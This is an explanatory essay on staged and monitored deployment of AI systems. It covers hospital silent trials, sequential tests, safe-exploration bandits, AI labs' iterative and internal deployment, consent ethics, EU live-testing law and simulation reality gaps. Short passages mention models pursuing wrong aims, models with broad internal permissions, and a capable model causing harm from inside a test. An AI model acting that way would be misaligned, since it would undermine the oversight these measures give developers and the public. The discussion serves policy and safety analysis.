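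There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote both the review and the kidney study, would like these trials to become mandatory. The case for this is strong if the aim is to catch faults like the wrong file format, which are easy to find in a silent trial and dangerous to discover later. But if a mandatory trial measured only AUC, the hospital would still know little about whether patients benefit.

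Even a well-designed silent trial can't show how staff react to the output, because staff never see it. A nurse may trust a reassuring score and stop watching a patient who looks unwell, a tendency known as automation bias. Another may ignore the alarms because most are false. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical models after development and found signs of automation bias, extra work for staff and tools that did not fit how people worked.

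A silent trial also can't show what would have happened if the candidate's decisions had been carried out where they differed from the incumbent's. If the candidate would have sent a patient to a specialist and the incumbent did not, the trial records the disagreement but not how the patient would have fared with the specialist.

### From 1% to everyone

In a live rollout, the organisation lets the candidate decide a small share of cases and leaves the rest to the incumbent. It should choose the cases at random and run both policies at the same time, so that both groups face the same conditions, such as winter weather, staff shortages and power cuts. A website can do this by converting each user's identifier into a number from 0 to 99. Users with the number 0 get the candidate at the 1% stage, and users with numbers 0 to 4 get it at the 5% stage. Users who start with the candidate therefore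 keep it as its share grows.

Randomly assigning individual patients does not work well when staff carry habits from one patient to the next. A doctor who sees the model's warnings for some patients may start looking for the same signs in others. Hospitals can avoid this by assigning whole wards or teams, as Kim and colleagues plan to do with groups of caregivers. Random assignment also leaves open whether the people in the first group should have to consent.

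A common schedule goes from 1% of cases to 5%, then 25%, then 100%. At the invented hospital, this means 100, 500, 2,500 and 10,000 patients a month. If the candidate harms one more patient in 1,000 than the incumbent, it is expected to harm 0.1, 0.5, 2.5 and 10 more patients a month at these stages. The 1% stage is useful mainly for finding gross faults, such as a model that flags everyone, because 100 patients are far too few to measure a harm that affects one in 200.

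The candidate's changing share of patients can distort the results. Suppose the two policies are equally safe, and flu raises the rate of harm to 1% in January before it falls to 0.5% in February. The candidate has 5% of patients in January and 25% in February. Pooled over both months, its rate of harm is 0.58%, against 0.78% for the incumbent. The candidate seems a quarter safer only because most of its patients came in February, when the rate was lower. Analysts avoid this error by comparing the two groups within each month and then combining the comparisons.

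Before the rollout, the team should write down what it will measure and how large a difference would matter. If it waits for the results, it can easily find something that looks alarming or encouraging. With 20 unrelated measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The hospital might choose missed deteriorations as its main measure, with deaths and waiting times as further safeguards.

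The written plan also needs a stopping rule, which states what result will end the rollout, and a way to roll back to the old system. Rollback is quick on a website if the old software is still running. OpenAI used it in 2025 to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model. It is harder on a hospital ward where staff have abandoned the old routine. Rollback also can't undo harm already done, so the worse and less reversible the possible harm, the smaller the early stages should be.

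### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If the two policies are equally good, a test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. But a team worried about harm will look every day, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. The table shows what happens if the team applies the ordinary test at equally spaced looks and stops at the first significant result.

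| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ten separate experiments would give a 40% chance of a false alarm. Ten looks at one experiment give only a 19% chance, because each look reuses the earlier data. But the chance rises with every further look, and a team that never stopped looking would eventually get a false alarm. The team could then abandon a good policy or, if the random error is in the candidate's favour, release a useless one to everyone.

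A team that plans its looks at the data in advance can require stronger evidence at each one. The ordinary test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. With five looks, a threshold of 2.41 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Another scheme lowers the threshold at each look, using 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. It loses little sensitivity at the final look, but only a very large difference can stop the rollout at the first, so it is a poor choice when early harm is the main worry.

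Other sequential tests stay valid however often the team looks. One such test works like a series of fair bets. The team starts with a score of 1 and picks a ratio r, the increase in harm it most wants to detect. Let q be the candidate's current share of patients. Each time a patient comes to harm, the team multiplies the score by

- r / (1 − q + qr) if the candidate decided that patient's care,
- 1 / (1 − q + qr) if the incumbent did.

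If the policies are equally safe, a proportion q of the harmed patients will have been assigned to the candidate, and the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A team that stops when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout, even if it checks after every patient.

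Suppose each policy has half the patients and the team wants to detect a doubling of harm. The multipliers are 4/3 for each patient harmed under the candidate and 2/3 for each patient harmed under the incumbent. After 22 harmed patients under the candidate and eight under the incumbent, the score is about 21.9, and the team stops. At the 5% stage, the multipliers are about 1.90 and 0.95. The team can carry its score from one stage to the next because the average multiplier is 1 whatever share of patients the candidate has. The flu season causes no error for the same reason.

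Because of this flexibility, the test generally needs more data than a single look at a planned date. A low score does not prove that the candidate is safe, because too few patients may have been harmed so far to raise it. Before widening the rollout, the team needs an upper limit on how much worse the candidate could be. It can get one from a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true difference.

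### Exploring above a performance floor

Some algorithms decide case by case how much to experiment. They may try a new decision only if the total performance so far would stay above a set share of what the incumbent would have achieved. In symbols, with performance measured so that higher is better, the condition is

L ≥ (1 − α) × B

where L is a cautious estimate of the total, including the new decision, B is the total expected from the incumbent alone, and α is the loss that the organisation will accept. If the condition fails, the incumbent decides the case.

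For example, a bank's web page gets clicks from 10% of visitors, and the bank is willing to lose 5% of those clicks. Over 10,000 visits it expects 1,000 clicks, so it can lose 50. It can therefore show a new offer to 500 visitors, because even if none of them click, it expects to lose only 50 clicks. If the offer does well, the extra clicks can offset losses from further experiments.

The rule protects the total outcome but not each person's outcome. This hardly matters for clicks, but in the hospital the same 5% would allow two or three more missed deteriorations a month. A good month could also allow riskier experiments in the next, and those may harm people who did not benefit from the earlier gains.

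Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, set a stricter floor that allows no loss. They developed the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) for tasks such as ordering search results. An earlier method with a floor had to solve an optimisation problem before every decision, which is too slow for a search engine.

1. The incumbent makes the decisions, and the program records each outcome and the probability of each decision.
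2. The program trains a candidate on these records, using importance weights.
3. From the same records, it calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance and an upper bound on that of the policy in use.
4. If the candidate's lower bound is at least as high as the other policy's upper bound, the candidate takes over. Its decisions then provide new records, and the process continues.

The bounds are wide when the incumbent rarely made some decision. If its smallest recorded probability is 1%, a single outcome can count 100 times. After 10,000 records, one part of the formula alone makes each bound about 0.09 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so the candidate can take over only if its estimate is at least 0.17 higher than the incumbent's.

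Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time SEA has at least a 90% chance of not deploying a worse policy. The guarantee applies to each check separately, and the program checks after every decision, so the risk of a bad deployment at some point in a long run can be much higher than 10%, as with repeated rounds of Daedalus. But they saw no bad deployments in their experiments.

Those experiments used three text classification datasets and three search ranking datasets, with simulated clicks. SEA never performed worse than the incumbent. When clicks were almost random, a method without a performance floor did worse than the incumbent early on on one of the ranking datasets. On the other two, that method went on to find improvements, while SEA never released a new policy.

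A version that compared plain averages instead of bounds was also safe in every experiment, and often improved sooner. In one text task with perfect feedback, it had gained 1,936 correct answers over the incumbent after 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,083 for SEA. After a million decisions the gap was relatively small, at 564,201 to 540,070. The bounds slowed early improvement and prevented no failures in these tests. They would be more useful on a hospital ward, where a bad deployment could harm patients.

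*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) proposes releasing several policies together, provided each passes a test against the floor. Records from one policy give precise estimates only for candidates that resemble it, so an organisation that releases a single policy each time tends to keep approving similar ones. Releasing a varied set gives a wider range of candidates a fair chance of approval. The paper's guarantee, too, applies to each round separately.

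### Iterative deployment at AI companies

Developers of language models often call gradual release "iterative deployment". In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 (the numbers that make up the model) over nine months, starting with smaller versions. OpenAI's stated reasons are that nobody can foresee all the ways people will use or misuse a general-purpose model, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Today companies more often limit who can use a model or which of its abilities they can use.

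The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* also accepts that dangerous abilities may become apparent only after release, but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should intervene earlier, before anyone develops the model. The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the first failure would be. A limited release is a good way to find a failure that is likely to be small and reversible, but learning from the first failure is no use if it could be a catastrophe.

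Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a plan to do some of the correction before release. If its researchers see signs that a model is pursuing the wrong aims, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Anthropic would begin to roll out the model, to its own researchers as well as customers, only once the model appeared well aligned, and would then monitor it for problems the tests had missed.

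In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to selected technology partners but not to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, explains that the aim was to let defenders get ahead before other developers had similar models. Such a release can limit harm, but unlike a randomised stage, it is a poor guide to what the public would do with the model, because selected partners are not typical users.

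A company's own staff usually get to use a new model first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Staff can report problems quickly, and a company can withdraw the model without disrupting customers.

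But a model can be risky even when few people use it. Apollo Research notes that models in internal use may have weaker safeguards than public ones and broader permission to change code, run commands and reach important systems. A fault in a model that helps build its successor could affect everyone who uses the successor. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a powerful model even while the company is only storing it. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, therefore wants some evaluations done well before public release.

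Delaying only the public stage leaves these risks in place. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company's internal systems can get further and further ahead of those outsiders have been able to examine.

### A fixed wait before internal use

A November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), proposes banning companies from using a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model works on long tasks, take longer to find in more capable models.

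The waiting period would start when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. If the company later changed the weights, the hash would no longer match. A version would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

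Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next round of training too, but expected companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer delay, with only models trained at least nine months earlier allowed to help with AI research.

Anthropic adopted a narrower wait later that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and that the delay could grow. Unlike annawang's rule, this wait lets staff use the model for other work straight away.

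The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Six waits would add up to 84 days. They would delay the company less if researchers could make progress on the next model without the previous one's help, because the waits would then overlap with other work.

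Existing testing standards also suggest a longer period. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. That is about four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic waited. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

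Even with a longer wait, a developer could run a few easy tests and let the days pass, because the rule fixes the time available for testing but not what the company does with it. annawang mentions the alternative of ending the wait only when the model meets some condition. That would tie the wait to evidence, but someone would have to choose the condition and check it. A company that waits may also fall behind competitors that don't, which is a reason to put the rule in law, as annawang suggests.

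Supporters of staged release object that a 90-day wait before real use will not reveal any failures that appear only in real use, and that the model will still be new to the company's systems when the wait ends. A company could address this by following the wait with a gradual internal rollout, in which a few teams use the model first, with narrow permissions and a stopping rule. Testing the model during the wait is also risky, because a model capable enough to require the wait may be able to cause harm from inside a test.

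## The case for consent and public permission

Starting with 5% of patients keeps the expected harm at the invented hospital small, but it doesn't justify exposing those patients to the risk without asking them.

Supporters of consent think the hospital has to answer this question even if its forecast is good. A surgeon who expects an operation to succeed 99 times in 100 still needs the patient's permission, because the patient bears the risk and may weigh it differently. In the same way, an organisation that forecasts acceptable harm has estimated how much risk it would impose on people, but the estimate does not entitle it to impose that risk.

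The forecast also depends on which harms the test's builders decide to count and which groups they report separately, and statistics can't settle those choices. Suppose the candidate cuts missed deteriorations from 50 to 40 a month. They fall from 45 to 30 among 9,000 of the patients but rise from five to ten among the other 1,000, who speak little of the staff's language. The candidate passes if the hospital looks only at the total, but a hospital that looks at both groups has to decide whether sparing 15 patients justifies harming five others. It may never face that decision if nobody recorded patients' languages. The total also leaves out pain, fear and hours of waiting, which patients might have asked the hospital to measure.

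Supporters disagree about who must give permission. Doctors running a trial normally ask each participant. Scholars of public policy more often want the affected communities to share control of the test. When a risk falls on a whole street or town, some supporters would leave the decision to an elected body.

### Preconditions for simulating people in public policy

Luo and colleagues discuss two dangers of simulations in which language models play members of the public. The first is misuse. A simulated crowd can help a city plan an evacuation, or help an attacker cause as much disruption as possible. Simulated immigrants could show which services help families find work and housing, but a hostile government could use them to find the most effective way to deport people. The second is an honest error that technical checks miss. Because neither good intentions nor technical skill protects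 against both dangers, Luo and colleagues set three preconditions for using such a simulation in an important decision.

A city housing office might want to simulate how homeless people would respond to a new way of ranking them for housing. Under the first precondition, it must not treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical findings. Its records might show that one ethnic group often refuses the homes it offers. If the group refused because past offers were in places where it met hostility, a model trained on these records may still represent refusal as a trait of the group. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake, since past policy shaped all of them. Once the result appears in an official document, later modellers may use it as a baseline.

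The office would therefore have to gather data with the group, check the model against members' reports as well as old records, and state which differences within the group the model can't capture. If it can't do this, it should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently. But the office would then have to choose a housing policy for everyone without an estimate of how it affects the people left out.

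The second precondition is participation. People who have lived in shelters may notice false assumptions that technical reviewers miss, such as the idea that anyone offered a room will take it even if they have to give up their dog. Participation also matters for democracy, because how to divide scarce housing is a political question, and a simulation can make it look technical and shift power to the modellers and whoever hired them. Officials who can't question the model may defer to it.

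Luo and colleagues think homeless people should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, rather than only comment on a finished simulation. They should also help check the model, and any mismatch with their experience counts as a failure of the model. Before the office acts on the results, it should explain to them in plain language the results and what the model leaves out, and give them a formal opportunity to contest its interpretation.

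A mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but treating every one as the model's failure goes too far. People can misjudge how they would act under a rule they have never lived under, and those who come to meetings may differ from those who stay away. The proposal also doesn't settle who would decide a dispute between the office and the community.

The third precondition is accountability. If the simulation leads to a harmful policy, the developer, the housing office and the politician who approved the policy can each blame the others. American law offers remedies when a policy falls hardest on a protected group, but a claimant needs to trace the harm to a decision by an identifiable person or body. The office would have to officially record who commissioned and validated the simulation, who chose the scenarios and what the simulation can't capture. Someone independent of the office would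 control the validation, and affected people would have a defined way to challenge the simulation and its use. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish reports on how they built each simulation and whom they consulted, and to update the reports as agencies use the simulation. These demands are the easiest to adopt because much of the work is record-keeping.

Luo and colleagues argue for the preconditions but do not test them on an agency. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) draw on design work in emergency preparedness. They also find the outputs of such simulations hard to validate, but conclude that the simulations can become useful when designers fit them to an institution's practices and constraints and use them to complement existing tools. Emergency planning is a favourable case, because the planners and the crowd both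 want everyone to get out safely. The housing office and the people on its list may want different things, so there is a stronger case for giving those people power over the simulation.

### New technology as a social experiment

Live tests raise the question of consent more directly because they involve real people. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if there is too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Driverless cars fit this definition when he wrote, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. He considers introducing such a technology an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one.

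Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its social effects are unknown. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Better prediction is only a partial solution, because some effects will still be surprises. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing technologies gradually, with monitoring and ethical conditions.

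Van de Poel rejects individual consent as the main condition. It may be impossible to find everyone a technology could affect. Even if everyone could be found, any one of them could veto a project that would greatly benefit the rest. A patient in a drug trial usually bears the risk alone, whereas an explosion at a chemical plant threatens the whole neighbourhood. Consent also has to be informed, but the risks of a new technology may still be unknown. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring a unanimous vote would still be too strict, and doubts that a majority vote would count as consent.

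He therefore derived 16 conditions from the principles behind three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the results and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid dependence on the technology; avoid weakening society's resilience |
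| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

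An organisation that simulates first, studies its records and then releases in stages may satisfy most of the first row, but few of its engineers' methods apply to the last two rows. Collective approval creates a danger that a majority will sacrifice a few people for the common good. Van de Poel relies on the remaining conditions about autonomy and justice to prevent this.

He treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override. This flexibility makes sense for technologies as different as sunscreen and nuclear power, but a company could claim that its product's urgent benefits override whichever condition is inconvenient. An outside body would have to judge such claims.

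### European rules on live tests

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so the invented hospital's candidate could well fall under it. Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real cases before putting it on the market. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 141*, calls for safeguards because of what such tests could do to individuals. The main ones are:

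- The company sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- Each subject freely gives informed consent before taking part. Under Article 61, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the company must first explain the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause.
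- Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, though the company can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- The company reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it can't reduce the danger. It remains liable for any damage.

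The rule on reversal applies to decisions, whereas van de Poel's condition applies to harm. A doctor can overrule the model and call a patient back for review, but may not be able to undo the harm if the patient got worse in the meantime.

As an exception to its consent requirement, the Act lets police test a system without asking people if asking would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may harm those people, and the police must delete the people's data afterwards. People who don't know about a test are unlikely to be able to complain that it harmed them, so their protection from harm depends on the authorities.

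Consent requirements may also fail to cover people outside the test. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which includes the patient the model assesses but probably not a patient who waits longer because the model sent someone else to the specialist.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in further products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow live tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. A country that does so must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan, agreed between the company and an authority, and must notify the European Commission before using it. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent, but need not include the rule that decisions must be reversible. This omission is understandable, since actions such as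 a car's turn can't be undone, but it removes a protection from tests that could cause serious physical injury.

A company can instead join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. If the sandbox involves live cases, the authority and the company must agree on safeguards, and the authority can stop the test if the risks can't be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but stays liable for damage to third parties. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) notes that personal data used in a sandbox must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned.

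Every member state must have at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The EU's AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises, which include many assistants whose developer also made the underlying model.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) |
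| 2 August 2026 | The extended rules on live tests begin to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes must be operating |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties begin for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The main duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act requires consent for a live test but not for the use of a finished product. A hospital that took part in a six-month trial would need each patient's consent, but if it bought the same model after release, the Act would not require it to ask anyone. A company can therefore avoid asking for consent by skipping the live test. Until December 2027, it could also release an Annex III system without meeting the Act's main high-risk duties, although other laws, such as those on data protection and medical devices,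 would still apply.

### Live testing by British financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and financial advisers, runs a less formal scheme called AI Live Testing. The FCA and its technical partner help firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers to test and monitor it. The scheme relies on existing rules, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It has no separate consent rule like the EU's Article 61.

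In December 2025 the FCA named the first participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Testing had only recently begun, so the announcement covered the firms and their intended uses, such as handling complaints, but included no results for customers. To judge whether supervision can replace consent, outsiders would need to know how many customers a test affected, how many it harmed and whether the regulator ever required a firm to stop.

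### Why people object to experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of public attitudes to such experiments, with 5,873 participants and topics from health care to the design of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. One group read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, another that the director would put up posters, and a third that the director would assign patients at random to one method or the other and compare the results. Each group then rated how appropriate the decision was.

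People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even though others found both policies acceptable. Education and scientific literacy made no difference, and relevant professionals reacted the same way. Some participants thought a policy needed consent if it applied to half the population but not if it applied to everyone. Others assumed experts already knew, or should know, which policy worked. Neither belief fully explained the results.

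Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn studied experiments by companies and found that people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. Heck and colleagues (2020) responded with five preregistered studies of 1,955 people. Each person rated both policies and the experiment, and many still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. In 2023 Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis reported that the aversion does not appear to generalise. The aversion seems to be real in some settings, but an organisation can't assume that the public will object to every trial.

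A patient may reasonably object to a trial because chance decides their treatment or because they distrust whoever designed it, and these studies do not show that such objections are mistaken. But the studies show a risk in asking the public only about the trial. If people reject it, the hospital may introduce the new model for everyone. That is also an experiment on patients, and without a control group, the hospital may never learn whether the model harmed them. It would be fairer to ask people to compare the trial with both keeping the current system and switching to the new model without a test. The 2020 studies suggest that some people would still object to the trial.

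Requiring everyone's consent can also make a test less informative. Suppose 1,000 of the invented hospital's 10,000 monthly patients are too ill or confused to consent, and 23 of the 50 missed deteriorations occur among them. A trial limited to the other 9,000 would leave out 10% of the patients but 46% of the missed deteriorations. The hospital would then have to use the model on such patients without having tested it on them, or never use it for them.

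### What public permission can replace

A pedestrian can't give or refuse consent every time a test car passes. If every resident had to agree, one refusal could keep the cars off a street, and visitors would still have no say. Van de Poel proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, which can replace individual consent where people share a risk and can't avoid it. Such approval is a poor substitute for consent where asking each person is practical, as with a conscious patient or a bank's customer.

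Approval also can't replace other protections. Residents still need to know which cars are being tested and whom to call about a dangerous one, and anyone injured by a car still needs compensation. A pedestrian's right to withdraw means little if using it requires staying indoors, so the approving body has to protect people in other ways, such as keeping the cars away from schools, limiting their speed and ending the test after a set number of incidents.

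It also matters which level of government gives permission. Countries that apply the UN driving regulations can approve a type of vehicle, but that does not give the residents of a particular street a say in where tests take place. A city council is closer to those residents, but it may have less expertise and may want the investment that a test would bring. An online assistant's mistakes can affect people in many countries, and there may be no elected body that represents them all.

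Whoever decides also needs to know how much risk they are approving. Suppose a company forecasts one crash per million miles and asks a council to approve a six-month test of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. The cars would cover about 900,000 miles, so the council would expect about 0.9 crashes. If the true rate is five times higher, the expected number is 4.5, and the council might have refused had it known. It would therefore have good reason to ask how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were.

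## How well forecasts have matched results

A council could judge a company's earlier forecasts by three standards: whether they ranked the candidate policies correctly from best to worst, whether they predicted the right direction of change (a policy expected to reduce harm did reduce it), and whether they predicted the right size of effect. The council needs accurate effect sizes to weigh 0.9 expected crashes against the benefits of a test.

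Suppose three candidates at the invented hospital would lead to 40, 45 and 55 missed deteriorations a month, compared with 50 under the incumbent. A forecast of 20, 30 and 70 ranks the candidates correctly and correctly predicts whether each would raise or lower the number, but it makes every effect at least three times its true size. A forecast of 38, 42 and 48 is much closer and also ranks the candidates correctly, but it wrongly predicts that the third would reduce missed deteriorations. The hospital might then release that candidate and miss five more deteriorations a month.

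Checking whether a method meets these standards requires both a forecast and a real result, and many simulations have no real result to compare against. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched combinations of AI policies and scored them partly by how much harm laypeople would think each one prevents in a written scenario. These scores may, as intended, help officials decide what to study further, but they can't show whether a policy would reduce harm.

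### Driving simulators and real cars

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure the reality gap in driving or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 55 compare against a complete real system, in which the scene, the sensors and the car's controls are all real, and 50 of those 55 involve experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.

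Of the studies in the survey, 109 covered scenes and other road users, 105 covered what the sensors perceive, and 62 covered the car's own behaviour and planning. Only seven covered localisation, which is how the car works out its position. These counts show which parts of a simulation researchers study most, but not which parts differ most from reality. Localisation might be easy to simulate, or researchers might have neglected it.

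The survey also doesn't show how often a difference between simulation and reality changes the result of a test. A more realistic camera image may not affect the car's braking, while a delay of a tenth of a second, too short to notice in a video, adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and can turn a near miss into a collision. Only 34 of the studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that matching results from two simulators do not imply that either simulator matches a real car.

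They ask for collections of paired tests, in which the same software is run on the same scene in simulation and in reality, with counts of the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in reality. An overall rate of agreement can hide the second kind, which is the dangerous one. Suppose a real car fails in 20 of 1,000 scenes, and the simulator predicts ten of those failures plus ten that don't happen. The results match in 98% of scenes, but the simulator missed half of the real failures.

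### Artificial rain

Rain is one effect that is hard to reproduce. Engineers can't schedule real rain, so they often spray water over a test site. This physical simulation has a reality gap, as computer models do.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rain measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor test site. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. The shortfall grew from 13% to 38%, so a sensor that passed at the highest setting had been tested in much lighter rain than 50 millimetres an hour.

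The size and speed of the drops also matter. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar, or laser scanner, detected fewer points on a target as the artificial rain got heavier, but the number rose again at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the rise to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. An engineer who relied on the rainfall settings alone might wrongly conclude that very heavy rain interferes less with lidar than lighter rain does.

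Xia and colleagues measured their artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven even at a single setting. They compared its drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and the lidar's readings with 728 samples taken in real rain. They could then choose the paths through the spray that best represented real rain and state the equivalent intensity, such as 11.54 ± 0.31 millimetres an hour for one path. These comparisons make the sensor test more credible, but they don't show how a car would brake in a storm.

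### Language models as simulated populations

To simulate a population, researchers have a language model answer as many different people, one at a time.

1. They write a profile of each person from survey answers or records of behaviour. It might describe a 35-year-old who shops often and likes electronics.
2. They give the model the profile, a question, the permitted answers and instructions on the format of the reply.
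3. They repeat this for every profile and add up the answers, as in a survey.
4. To estimate the effect of a change, they run each profile with the old version and the new one, and average the differences.

Some profiles, called digital twins, imitate real individuals. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, so that others could build twins and compare them with the real people. Their first analyses suggested that twins could predict people's behaviour well. The preregistered comparisons in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) were less favourable and found systematic distortions.

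*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures whether digital twins' answers to a question differ from one another as the real people's answers do, and whether each twin reproduces its own person's pattern of answers across many questions. Neither measure shows that twins would react to a new policy as people do.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

If a model's answers are 10 points too high both with and without a persuasive message, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the message is correct. If the answers are 4 points too low without the message and 4 points too high with it, each answer is closer to the truth, but the estimated effect is 8 points too large.

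Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their actions. Three language models answered in the role of each participant. On a 100-point scale, their answers differed from the real ones by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, which was almost as close as two simple statistical regressions came (23.0 and 23.7). But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' estimates (4.3 to 4.4).

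The regressions had an advantage because they learned from real participants' answers. The three models were also small and are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so newer ones may do better. Forecasters would still need to check a better model's estimates of effects separately. When Li and Ji added examples of similar people's answers to the prompt, all three models predicted individual answers more accurately, but the errors in their estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of effects on action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

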